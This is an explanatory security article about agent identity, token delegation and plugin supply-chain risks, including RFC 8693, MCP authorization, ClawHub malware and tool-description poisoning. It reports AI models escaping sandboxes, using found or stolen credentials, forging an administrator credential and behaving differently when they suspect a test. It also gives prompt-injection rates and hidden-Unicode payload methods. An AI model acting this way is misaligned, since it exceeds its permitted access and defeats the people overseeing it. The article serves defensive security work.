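With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program creates a key pair, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the program signs a short statement containing the request type, address, time and a unique number. The service checks that the signature is valid, the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and the statement is new. A thief who copies the token from a log can't sign the statement. If the thief also copies a signed statement, they can't use it for a different address, or use it a second time if the service remembers the unique numbers.

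Mutual TLS does a similar job when the connection opens. In ordinary web traffic, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too. The issuer puts the fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the service checks that it matches the certificate used on the connection.

Mutual TLS suits traffic inside a company that uses SPIFFE, because every program already has a certificate. It causes trouble where a proxy between client and service ends one connection and opens another, because the service then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the client's. DPoP statements are sent with the request, so they can usually pass through a proxy, but each program has to sign a statement for every request and each service has to add the checks.

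NIST says DPoP can mitigate many token theft scenarios. It doesn't help when the attacker controls the program, because the attacker can have the program sign requests. It also fails if the private key is stored next to the token. The Drift attacker might have taken both after reaching the product's cloud environment. A hardware-backed key can't be copied because it stays inside a protected chip that signs requests without releasing the key, so the attacker loses access when the defenders remove them from the machine.

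### Choosing the identity and the credential

If the invoice company runs ten copies of the invoice agent at month end under one identity, the registry stays short and permissions are easy to manage. But the logs can't show which copy sent a bad payment request, and blocking that copy blocks the other nine. Giving each copy its own identity lets an administrator stop one and leave the rest working. It also creates many short-lived names, which are of little use unless the registry links each one to its agent type and owner.

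The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, and lists one identity per model or per function as alternatives for less sensitive work. A sensible compromise is to grant permissions by type and log activity by copy. The ten copies share a type name, which the payment rules use, and each adds a unique suffix for the logs.

The same paper is less consistent about groups of agents. It advises companies to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption, but it also describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share a service-account identity. The invoice company's agents are such a crew. Better protection for the shared key wouldn't stop a compromised mail agent from using the payment agent's rights, so the advice against shared accounts should take precedence.

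For the strength of the controls, the paper sorts agents by their capability and by the risk of what they can reach.

| Capability and risk | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low risk | Answering common public questions | Short-lived, narrow service account; registration; basic logging and rotation |
| High capability, low risk | Automating internal work with low-impact data | Short-lived, narrow tokens; alerts on unusual access |
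| Low capability, high risk | Reading sensitive data without changing it | Attestation; credentials for one task at a time; strict limits on which data |
| High capability, high risk | Payments, system administration, personal data | Short-lived identities; tokens that name both agent and user; continuous checks against policy; human approval |

The table reflects practitioners' considered judgement. No incident data supports its boundaries, and each company has to decide where "high" begins. The greater danger is classifying a component by its purpose. A reviewer who thinks of the parser as a file converter might put it in the top row, but the parser can send money while it uses the shared account. Components should be placed by the access they hold, so the parser moves up the table only after it gets its own account.

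The choice of credential follows from the row.

| Credential | Reason to choose it | Drawback | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | Works with old systems and needs no issuer | A copy works until someone cancels it | Old systems and low-risk, low-capability agents, until the company can replace it |
| Short-lived token | Expires without anyone acting | Stops working if the issuer fails | The default for most agents |
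| Hardware-backed key | A thief can't copy the key | Needs suitable machines and more skilled staff | High-risk, high-capability agents |

For the strictest cases, the Coalition for Secure AI describes a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't easily read. The environment creates a key and signs a statement linking the key to a measurement of the code inside. An attestation service checks the statement before issuing a credential. At the invoice company, the payments plugin is the best candidate for this protection, and the others can use ordinary short-lived tokens.

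### Agents that use credentials they find

An agent trying to finish a task may use a key that nobody gave it. NIST warns that agents can find orphaned credentials, working logins that no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access, even if the company has strictly limited the agents' own permissions.

Anthropic has tested whether its models use credentials or files from outside their sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

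That is a big improvement, but Mythos 5.2 still crossed the line in more than 50 scenarios. If a company's agents met 100 such situations, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Ordinary work probably gives agents less reason to cross the line than a test with no permitted solution. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

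In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, partly by using stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

A company should assume an agent can use any secret it can read. Secrets should therefore be kept out of the agent's working files, configuration, instructions, memory and chat history, and out of logs and support tickets that its plugins can open. If the agent can run commands, secrets should also be kept out of environment variables, because a command can print them. The broker arrangement also works well here, because the agent sends its request without a secret and a program outside the sandbox adds the credential if the request is allowed. The agent can still send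 the broker a harmful request, so the broker needs separate rules for each agent.

A central secret store must also withstand attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets. Storing fewer secrets helps, and that is the main advantage of credentials that programs obtain as they run.

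Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows the risk of keeping everyone's keys in one place. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found in January 2026 that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's whole database, which lacked a setting that should have limited what each visitor could see. The database held 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million agent tokens, each of which was enough to take over that agent's account.

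The researchers also found private messages in which agents had shared keys for other services, including OpenAI. A thief could have used those keys to get into accounts unrelated to Moltbook, as in the Drift theft. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. After the first fix, outsiders could still edit posts that other agents would read, and Moltbook closed the last gap just under three hours after the report. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw, so attackers may have found it too.

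Moltbook could have reduced the damage by storing only a fingerprint of each token. It could still have checked tokens against the fingerprints, but a thief couldn't feasibly have recovered a long random token from its fingerprint.

Moltbook's agent identities were also unreliable. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and a person could use a script to register as an agent. Moltbook issued credentials without checking what was receiving them, a check that attestation provides.

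### How the new system can fail

An agent loses its owner when that employee leaves or changes jobs. The agent keeps working, so nobody notices until something goes wrong, and nobody knows whether it is safe to turn off. The company can link the registry to its personnel records, so that a departure gives the deputy 14 days to take over or name a new owner. If neither happens, the registry refuses renewals. For the payment agent, someone should get a warning well before the deadline, because an unexpected stop could delay wages or supplier payments.

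Short-lived tokens can amount to permanent access if they can be renewed indefinitely. Many OAuth systems issue a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access tokens without another login, and a thief who steals one can do the same. SPIFFE credentials renew for as long as the registry entry exists. An agent from an abandoned pilot can therefore keep its access for years, even if each token lasts only an hour. To prevent this, the registry entry should have an end date, such as six months, after which the owner has to confirm that the agent still needs its access. Refresh tokens should also change at each use, so that if a thief and the real program both use the same one, the issuer can detect the reuse and cancel the access.

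A compromised issuer is the worst failure, because whoever holds its signing key can create valid tokens for any identity. Short lifetimes don't help, because the attacker can make a new token whenever one expires, and neither does proof of possession, because the attacker can put their own key's fingerprint in the token. Help Net Security reports that, in the attack NIST cites, foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Axios reports that one of OpenAI's internal models, in a separate test run, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

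The company should therefore rank the issuer among its most valuable targets. The signing key should stay in hardware that signs tokens without revealing the key, and test systems should have a different key that the payment system doesn't accept. The company can also compare the issuer's log of the tokens it created with the payment system's log of the tokens it accepted. A token that appears only in the payment system's log is probably a forgery. This works only if the attacker can't edit the issuer's log, so a copy should go to a system that the issuer's administrators don't control.

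The issuer can also break down. Some teams let requests through when a check is unavailable, which gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage. For highly capable agents, the Coalition for Secure AI says the gateways that enforce access must refuse requests in that case and fall back on a plan made in advance, such as human approval. At the invoice company, a clerk could release urgent payments by hand from a separate login until the issuer works again.

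## Passing a user's authority to an agent and from one agent to the next

Each of the invoice company's agents now has its own identity, so the payment system can tell the payment agent from the document parser. But when a clerk asks the payment agent to pay an invoice, the payment system also needs to check what the clerk is allowed to do. The payment agent serves the whole finance department and is allowed to make larger payments than most of the people who use it. If the payment system checks only the agent's permissions, a junior clerk can spend up to the agent's limit.

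### A compiler with two sources of authority

This is the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the records.

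Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to that directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the licence, with no way to state which it was using to open a file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

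The payment agent is in the same position. A clerk with a €5,000 limit asks it to pay €12,000. The payment system checks the agent's token, finds a limit of €20,000 and pays. This can happen without anyone deceiving the model. Telling the model to check the clerk's limit helps a little, but a model can make mistakes, and a sentence hidden in an invoice can override its instructions. The check belongs in a policy engine, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules.

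### The overlap rule

An agent working for a user should be able to do only what the user's rights, the agent's rights and the grant for the current task all allow:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task grant

The symbol ∩ means the part that the sets have in common. For spending limits, that is the smallest limit. If the clerk may pay up to €5,000, the payment agent may pay up to €20,000, and the task is to pay one invoice of €1,200, the limit is min(5,000, 20,000, 1,200), or €1,200.

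| What the payment system checks | Largest payment it allows |
|---|---|
| The agent | €20,000 |
| The agent and the clerk | €5,000 |
| The agent, the clerk and the task | €1,200 |

The rule also holds when the user has more authority than the agent. If the finance director may pay €50,000 and asks for a payment of €30,000, the agent's €20,000 limit blocks it, and someone has to make the payment another way. This is inconvenient, but an attacker who hijacks the agent while it works for the director still can't spend more than €20,000.

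The same comparison applies to suppliers, bank accounts and types of action. A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the number of payments, so an agent could still spend €12,000 in ten payments of €1,200. The grant should therefore name the invoice, and the payment system should refuse to pay it twice.

An access policy can easily leave out the task. An example policy in a Coalition for Secure AI paper allows a payment if the agent has the invoice role, the user is an accounts analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and a risk score is below 70. These conditions cover the agent and the user, but they would let the agent pay 5,000 against an invoice for 1,200. Elsewhere the paper suggests tying the token to the details of the transaction, which the payment system would also need.

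Some work doesn't start with a user's request. When a supplier's email starts the chain, the supplier has no rights inside the company to pass on, and no clerk has asked for anything. It is better to let the agents prepare the payment under their own, much smaller rights and have a clerk release it. The clerk's approval supplies both the user's rights and the task grant. If developers instead fill the gap with the name of a default clerk, the logs will show that clerk as the person behind payments they never saw.

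An agent may also serve several users at once. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes an agent in a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, and notes that current frameworks have no way to represent whose permissions apply. For reading, the safe choice is to use only the permissions all twelve share, because everyone in the channel will see the answer. For an action such as a payment, it seems natural to use the permissions of the person who asked, provided the agent's software can reliably identify that person.

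### Two hops, field by field

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent at 10:00 to get the €1,200 invoice paid. The invoice agent has to instruct the payment agent, which then calls the payments plugin. If the agents forwarded the clerk's token, every program that received it could do anything the token allows until it expired.

OAuth token exchange lets each agent trade the token it received for a weaker one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which engineers usually call RFC 8693. The agent sends the company's authorisation server a request with these main fields:

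- `subject_token`, a token for the person the work is for
- `actor_token`, a token for the agent doing the work
- `audience`, the service that will receive the new token
- `scope`, the actions that the new token should allow

The server, not the agent, sets the expiry time and usually reports it in the response. The clerk's original token and the two later ones might contain the following (the times are illustrative).

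| Field | Clerk's token | After the first exchange | After the second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Actor (`act`) | None | Invoice agent | Payment agent, with the invoice agent nested inside |
| Audience (`aud`) | Invoice agent | Payment agent | Payments plugin |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read suppliers, check payments, create payments | Check payments, create payments | Create payments |
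| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:30 | 10:06 | 10:03 |
| Transaction details | Up to €5,000 per payment | One invoice, €1,200 | One invoice, €1,200 |

RFC 8693 has no field for an amount, so the last row relies on the Rich Authorization Requests extension.

At each exchange, the server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. A `may_act` field in the clerk's token can authorize the invoice agent in advance. The server should also require the agent to log in before the exchange. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who has stolen one token can exchange it for others.

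The standard allows this narrowing but does not require it. The `audience` and `scope` fields are optional, and the server's own policy determines what the new token permits. A careless request can widen access, because a token covers every requested scope at every requested service. For example, if the invoice agent requests one token to read the supplier database and create payments, and lists both services and both scopes, the token may also let it create suppliers.

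The server also has to apply each agent's limits at the hop where that agent acts, because the last service in the chain won't. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the invoice agent may request payments only up to €3,000, the server has to write that limit into the token during the first exchange, or the payments plugin won't enforce it. The list of earlier actors is also weak evidence. An unsigned note to the OAuth mailing list, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues that the list can record a handover that never happened, so investigators should check it against the server's own log.

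### Delegation and impersonation

The tokens in the table are examples of delegation, in which one party acts for another and both identities stay visible. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which one party acts under another's identity and the service can't tell them apart. Omitting one field can turn delegation into impersonation. If the payment agent sends the clerk's token without an `actor_token`, the new token names only the clerk.

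The OpenID Foundation reports that its members have seen private equity firms let AI assistants read email and documents with a partner's credentials during merger work. They have also seen insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Everything the agents do is logged under the partner's or adjuster's name. The foundation doesn't say how many such cases there are.

Impersonation is sometimes unavoidable because many older systems accept only one name per request. If the invoice company's payment system is one of them, the broker in front of it can record both names and then log in as the clerk. The company should treat the broker's log as the authoritative record.

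Naming both parties doesn't by itself enforce the overlap rule. A payment system that reads only the subject will allow €5,000, and one that reads only the actor will allow €20,000. To test for this, the company can have a clerk request €6,000 and the finance director request €21,000, both through the agent. The system should refuse both requests.

### What newer standards add, and how finished they are

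Several newer mechanisms fill gaps in token exchange, but they are at different stages.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | The exact action, amount and recipient | Published standard, RFC 9396 |
| Transaction tokens | Facts that stay fixed along the whole chain | Late-stage draft in August 2026, with few implementations |
| Identity assertion grant | Central decisions about which plugins an employee's agents may use | OAuth draft, already the basis of a stable MCP extension |
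| AuthZEN | A common format for questions to a policy engine | Version 1.0 published |
| MCP authorisation rules | Tokens that work at one plugin only | Current version from July 2026, optional for plugins |

The company can use Rich Authorization Requests now, but the payment system has to process the structured description of the payment. If it reads only the scope, the €1,200 in the token has no effect.

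In the exchange above, a compromised invoice agent could still ask for a token for €4,900 instead of €1,200, and the clerk's limit would allow it. To solve this problem, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that a central service create one signed token when a request enters the company. The token contains a unique transaction number, the user's identity, the purpose and details such as the amount and the recipient. Every program passes it on unchanged, and any program can detect tampering by checking the signature. The token lasts minutes at most and works only inside one company or similar trust domain.

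This protects the €1,200 only once the service has created the token. If the invoice agent has already taken a thief's account number from a PDF, the transaction token will preserve the wrong number. The invoice company should therefore have the service look up the account in the supplier database instead of accepting it from the agent. Unlike an exchanged token, a transaction token isn't limited to one recipient, so it should supplement narrow access tokens, not replace them. An attacker who copies a transaction token may also be able to reuse it. A service can remember transaction numbers and refuse repeats, although according to the draft this is hard when several copies of a service share no memory.

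The draft had its working group's agreement in August 2026 and was awaiting a write-up. The OpenID Foundation said in March that implementations were not yet widespread, and *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) describes one open-source implementation. A version for agents, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), was still an individual's proposal in May. Token types also differ in how they record actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual proposal, would standardise this. Until there is such a standard, the company should test whether each token conversion preserves the agent's name.

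The identity assertion grant lets an agent use many plugins after the employee signs in once to the company's identity provider. Normally, the employee has to approve each plugin separately, and the administrator may never learn of these approvals. With the grant, the agent's application asks the provider for a signed statement addressed to a particular plugin's authorisation server. The provider issues the statement only if the company's policy allows the access, and the plugin's server exchanges it for an access token.

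MCP uses this in its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension. The Model Context Protocol blog describes the extension as stable, and *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates it to 18 June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the extension makes the company's identity provider the authoritative decision-maker for access to MCP servers. It would have helped with the kind of one-click grant that exposed Vercel, at least for plugins that support it. It determines whether the clerk may use the payments plugin, but not whether a particular payment is within the clerk's limit.

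The payment system can consult a policy engine for that decision. AuthZEN, also from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the request, which contains a subject, an action, a resource and context, and the yes-or-no response. The company can then change its policy engine without rewriting every plugin. It still has to supply the rules, and a badly written policy will still produce wrong decisions.

### What MCP now requires

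In MCP's terms, the plugin is a resource server that accepts tokens, the agent's application is the client, and a separate authorisation server issues the tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the plugin it wants to use when it requests a token, and requires the plugin to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. It also forbids the plugin from passing the agent's token on to the system behind it. The payments plugin therefore needs a separate token to call the payment system, which in this example means a third exchange.

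Passing the token on would be simpler, but it would work only if the payment system didn't check the token's audience. Even then, the payment system couldn't tell whether the agent or the plugin had made the call.

The same document describes a confused deputy problem that arises when a plugin connects agents to an outside service such as a file store. The plugin often has one fixed identity at that service for all its users. Once an employee has approved the plugin, the service may not prompt for approval again, so an attacker's application that connects through the plugin can use the earlier approval. MCP therefore requires the plugin to get the user's consent for each new application before forwarding the request.

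The July 2026 revision also ties a client's credentials to the server that issued them, so the client can't use them with a different one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Descope, an identity vendor, says the authorisation changes mostly formalise what mature servers already did.

Many plugins still don't follow the older rules. WorkOS (2026), another vendor with products in this area, says developers widely skip the audience check and don't name the plugin in the token request, though naming it has been required since June 2025. It gives no figures. Testing the audience check is simple. A tester sends a plugin a valid token intended for another plugin, and the plugin should refuse it.

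### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a central server to be available at every hop. Another family of tokens lets the holder add restrictions offline. The idea goes back to Hardy's own solution, the capability. The user hands the compiler an object that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, instead of typing a file name and relying on the compiler's rights. The compiler uses the user's capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, and a user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

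A macaroon, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2014, applies this to network services. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key. The issuer starts with its secret key *k* and an identifier, and each holder can add a condition:

- s₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payments only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice 4471, at most €1,200")

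The clerk's software sends the payment agent the identifier, both conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The payment system has *k*, so it can repeat the steps and compare the result. The payment agent can add a further condition by using s₂ as the next key. It can't remove the €1,200 limit, because that would require s₁, which can't be worked out from s₂.

Because macaroons rely on a shared secret, any service that can check one can also create one. Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead, so the payment system can check tokens without being able to issue them. Holders can also restrict a token offline by adding small logical rules.

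Choosing between central exchange and offline narrowing is mainly a choice about who sees the handovers.

| | Central token exchange | Macaroons and Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | The authorisation server, by policy | The holder, if its software does so |
| If the server is down | No new handovers | Handovers continue |
| Record of each handover | In the server's log | Only what holders add to the token |
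| Cancelling one branch | The server refuses further exchanges | Every service needs a list of cancelled tokens |
| Support in existing products | Part of the OAuth family | Needs special libraries |

For payments, the invoice company should use central exchange, because the chain is short and auditors will want the log. Offline narrowing suits an agent that starts hundreds of brief helpers to read documents, because a server request for each one would be slow. The agent can also combine the two methods by obtaining one restricted token from the server and narrowing it further for each helper.

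Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, argues that capabilities are the right answer for agents. The argument has a sound basis, since Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from conventional access control, not just another way to write down the same permissions. But Hardy's solution needs a program that reliably picks the right capability for each job. A compiler does this the same way every time, but a payment agent that holds both the clerk's €1,200 token and its own €20,000 token may use the larger one if something in an invoice leads the model to.

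So the payment agent shouldn't hold a €20,000 token. The authorisation server's policy can instead set €20,000 as a ceiling, which the server checks when the agent exchanges a clerk's token. The agent's own credential proves its identity and lets it request exchanges, but can't be used to make payments.

### Checking every request

A correct authorization decision can become outdated. In the customer support scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the system stored the "allow" that the scheduling component received at start-up. An attacker who later compromised the component could use the stored decision to access customers' accounts.

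The guidance recommends verifying identity and authorisation for each request at a central policy decision point, and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. At the invoice company, the payments plugin would check each payment with the policy engine just before making it. If an administrator removes the clerk's payment rights at 10:02, the engine will reject a payment at 10:03, even if the clerk's token is valid until 10:30.

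A fresh check wouldn't have been enough in the support scenario. The component had broad access, so a policy engine that checked only the component's rights would have allowed the request every time. The check has to include the task: whether this customer has an open ticket, whether the ticket concerns the account function in question, and whether a scheduling component has any reason to call that function. Under the overlap rule, a component that arranges appointments would have no right to change accounts.

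If each check takes 10 milliseconds, a job with 200 tool calls spends two seconds on checks, which is tolerable for an invoice but perhaps not for a live conversation. To reduce the delay, a company can store decisions about harmless reads for a minute and run a new check for anything that moves money, changes permissions or deletes records. A stored decision should apply only to the same user, agent, action and resource, and the system should discard it when the policy changes. In the support scenario, a stored "allow" for one customer's ticket would then not have given access to another customer's account.

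### Long chains and chains that cross companies

The longer a chain gets, the harder it is to see who started it. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and finally to an outside service, which may see only the last agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a maximum chain length. The authorisation server is well placed to enforce it because it handles each exchange and can keep its own count. The invoice company needs two agents between the clerk and the payments plugin, so the server can refuse a third. If the payment agent starts a helper, the exchange will fail, and someone will have to decide whether the helper should exist. Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, agents similarly shouldn't start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

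Short expiry times don't limit how long a chain lasts unless each token expires no later than the one before it. RFC 8693 leaves this to the server. If every hop gets a new five-minute token and each agent waits until the last moment to exchange its token, a chain of three hops can last 15 minutes, and agents that pass a task back and forth can keep getting new tokens indefinitely. The server should set each expiry to the earlier of five minutes from now and the expiry of the token it received.

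Cancelling the clerk's token doesn't cancel the others either. Under RFC 8693, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the payment agent's token would still work. The Coalition for Secure AI says that revocation should cascade, cancelling every token further down the chain. The server can do this by giving all tokens from one request the same grant number and telling each service to reject that number. A service that checks only signatures and expiry times will keep accepting the tokens until they expire, and cancelling them can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

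Much of this stops working outside the company. Suppose the payment agent asks a supplier's billing agent whether an invoice is still open. The supplier's authorisation server has no record of the clerk, and transaction tokens aren't valid there. In OAuth's draft method for identity chaining, which Agnihotri's software also implements, the company's server issues a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server, which checks it and issues its own token. The supplier controls that token, so the company can't shorten its lifetime and may not be able to cancel it.

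Before any of this, the two servers have to know and trust each other's keys. The OpenID Foundation says companies often do this with manual lists and unsigned information. It recommends its own OpenID Federation standard, in which organisations that both sides trust vouch for servers with signed statements. For separate customers on a shared platform, the Coalition for Secure AI requires both sides to agree to the delegation in a signed document that lists its scope and duration. The invoice company can't control what the supplier's agent does next, so it should send a request that reveals one invoice number and grants nothing else.

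### What a valid token cannot show

The payments plugin now receives a token with a valid signature, the right audience and two minutes left before it expires. The token identifies the clerk and the payment agent and allows one payment of €1,200. The plugin can therefore establish that the clerk had the authority, that the company's server approved the handover and that the payment is within every limit, but not that the agent is still trying to do what the clerk wanted.

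The clerk made the request at 10:00. By 10:02, the agents may have read a supplier's message, a tool's output or a note in memory that changed their plan, but the token would look the same. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests adding an intent field to tokens, with a value such as "process_invoice". This helps a policy engine refuse unrelated requests. But if the agent sets the value, a hijacked agent can set the expected one. The field is more useful if software records it when the clerk makes the request, before the agent has read anything from outside.

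The token may also fail to capture what the clerk intended. If it names the supplier but not the bank account, the agent can send €1,200 to a thief's account under the supplier's name without breaking any rule. Adding the account number closes that gap if the number comes from a reliable record. The agent can decide any detail the token leaves open, and for some tasks it is only useful if it can decide a lot. A token can specify "pay this invoice", but for "sort out our overdue suppliers" the nearest the company can get is a list of approved suppliers and a daily limit on total payments.

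## Choosing, installing and confining plugins

A narrow token limits which systems a plugin can reach, but not what the plugin does there. A mail plugin needs permission to send mail, so a malicious one can use a valid token to send the company's invoices to the plugin's author. The invoice company therefore also has to decide which plugins to install and how much each can access while it runs.

Some plugins are programs, such as MCP servers. Others are skills, which are folders containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes a few scripts. An agent follows the instructions using its own permissions, so a skill can do harm without containing any code.

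| How the plugin becomes the way in | What a reviewer would see | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It is malicious from the start | Often a demand to install something else first, or a command that fetches code from an unfamiliar address | Reading the whole package; a sandbox with no network access |
| Its name resembles a real plugin's | A plausible plugin from a publisher with no link to the real product | Starting from the product's own website, not from a search |
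| It is honest until an update | Nothing wrong in the approved version, then a small change in the next | Pinning the version; reading the changes before updating |
| Its tool description contains instructions | Text that directs the model, sometimes in invisible characters | Reading the raw text; substituting the company's own description |
| It is honest but vulnerable | Ordinary code that passes outside text to a database, command line or web request | Testing and quick fixes; narrow credentials to limit the damage |

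### The ClawHub skills

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026, and ClawHub is the public marketplace for its skills. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, and his OpenClaw agent checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (Koi, 2026). A single campaign appears to account for 335 of them. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February 2026.

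The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and Google Workspace tools, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program. Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. Mac users got a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, wallets, documents and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. A reviewer could have stopped most of this by asking why a YouTube summariser needs a separate program from an unknown address.

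Koi counted malicious skills but gives no figure for victims, and even the number of skills is uncertain. Koi raised its count to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had passed 10,700 skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) quotes a count of 1,184 from Antiy. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76 cases, all confirmed by hand, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

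### One extra line in an email plugin

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. A developer copied code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server. The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025.

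Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, little more than a week's worth at Koi's rate, so 300 is probably too high.

The developer used his real name and had a long record of legitimate projects, so checking his reputation would have found nothing. Checking whether Postmark itself had published the package would have exposed the problem on the first day. Restricting the plugin's network access might not have helped, because the hidden copy could leave as part of an ordinary email through the mail service that the plugin had to reach. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have worked, as would a rule at the mail service against unapproved recipients. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from machines that already had it.

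### Instructions in a tool's description

The model receives a tool's description before the user asks for anything, so an attacker can use the description to tell the model to read a file and send its contents elsewhere. The model may do this with other plugins' tools, without calling the attacker's, so the attacker's plugin needs no access of its own. At the invoice company, the mail agent's context includes both the parser's description and the mail plugin's tools. A hostile description could lead the mail agent to forward the mailbox even after the parser has its own account with narrow permissions.

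An attacker can hide text in a plugin's metadata from the person approving the plugin by using characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can still read. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) documents this in three independent server implementations.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often poisoning works. They ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models, mostly through frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. The tools really ran, and a server under the researchers' control recorded any secrets that arrived. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, but that figure covers three levels of evidence:

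- in 64.9% of the successes, the agent issued the attacker's tool call
- in 23.0%, the researchers also saw contact with the attacker's server
- in 12.1%, they confirmed that a secret had arrived

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in just under 3% of all runs.

The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none had a defence designed for this attack. The choice of model mattered far more, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't mean the agent stopped.

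*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that in an older benchmark, MCPTox, more capable models were often easier to exploit. The newer results suggest this no longer holds for the best-defended models. But most of the 45 scenarios build on published techniques, and an attacker who tailors the text to one model may do better.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them, so companies that use these frameworks have to check the descriptions themselves. A simple pattern-matching scanner, which the researchers built from the usual advice, is worth running as a first filter, but it caught only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

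### Honest plugins with weaknesses

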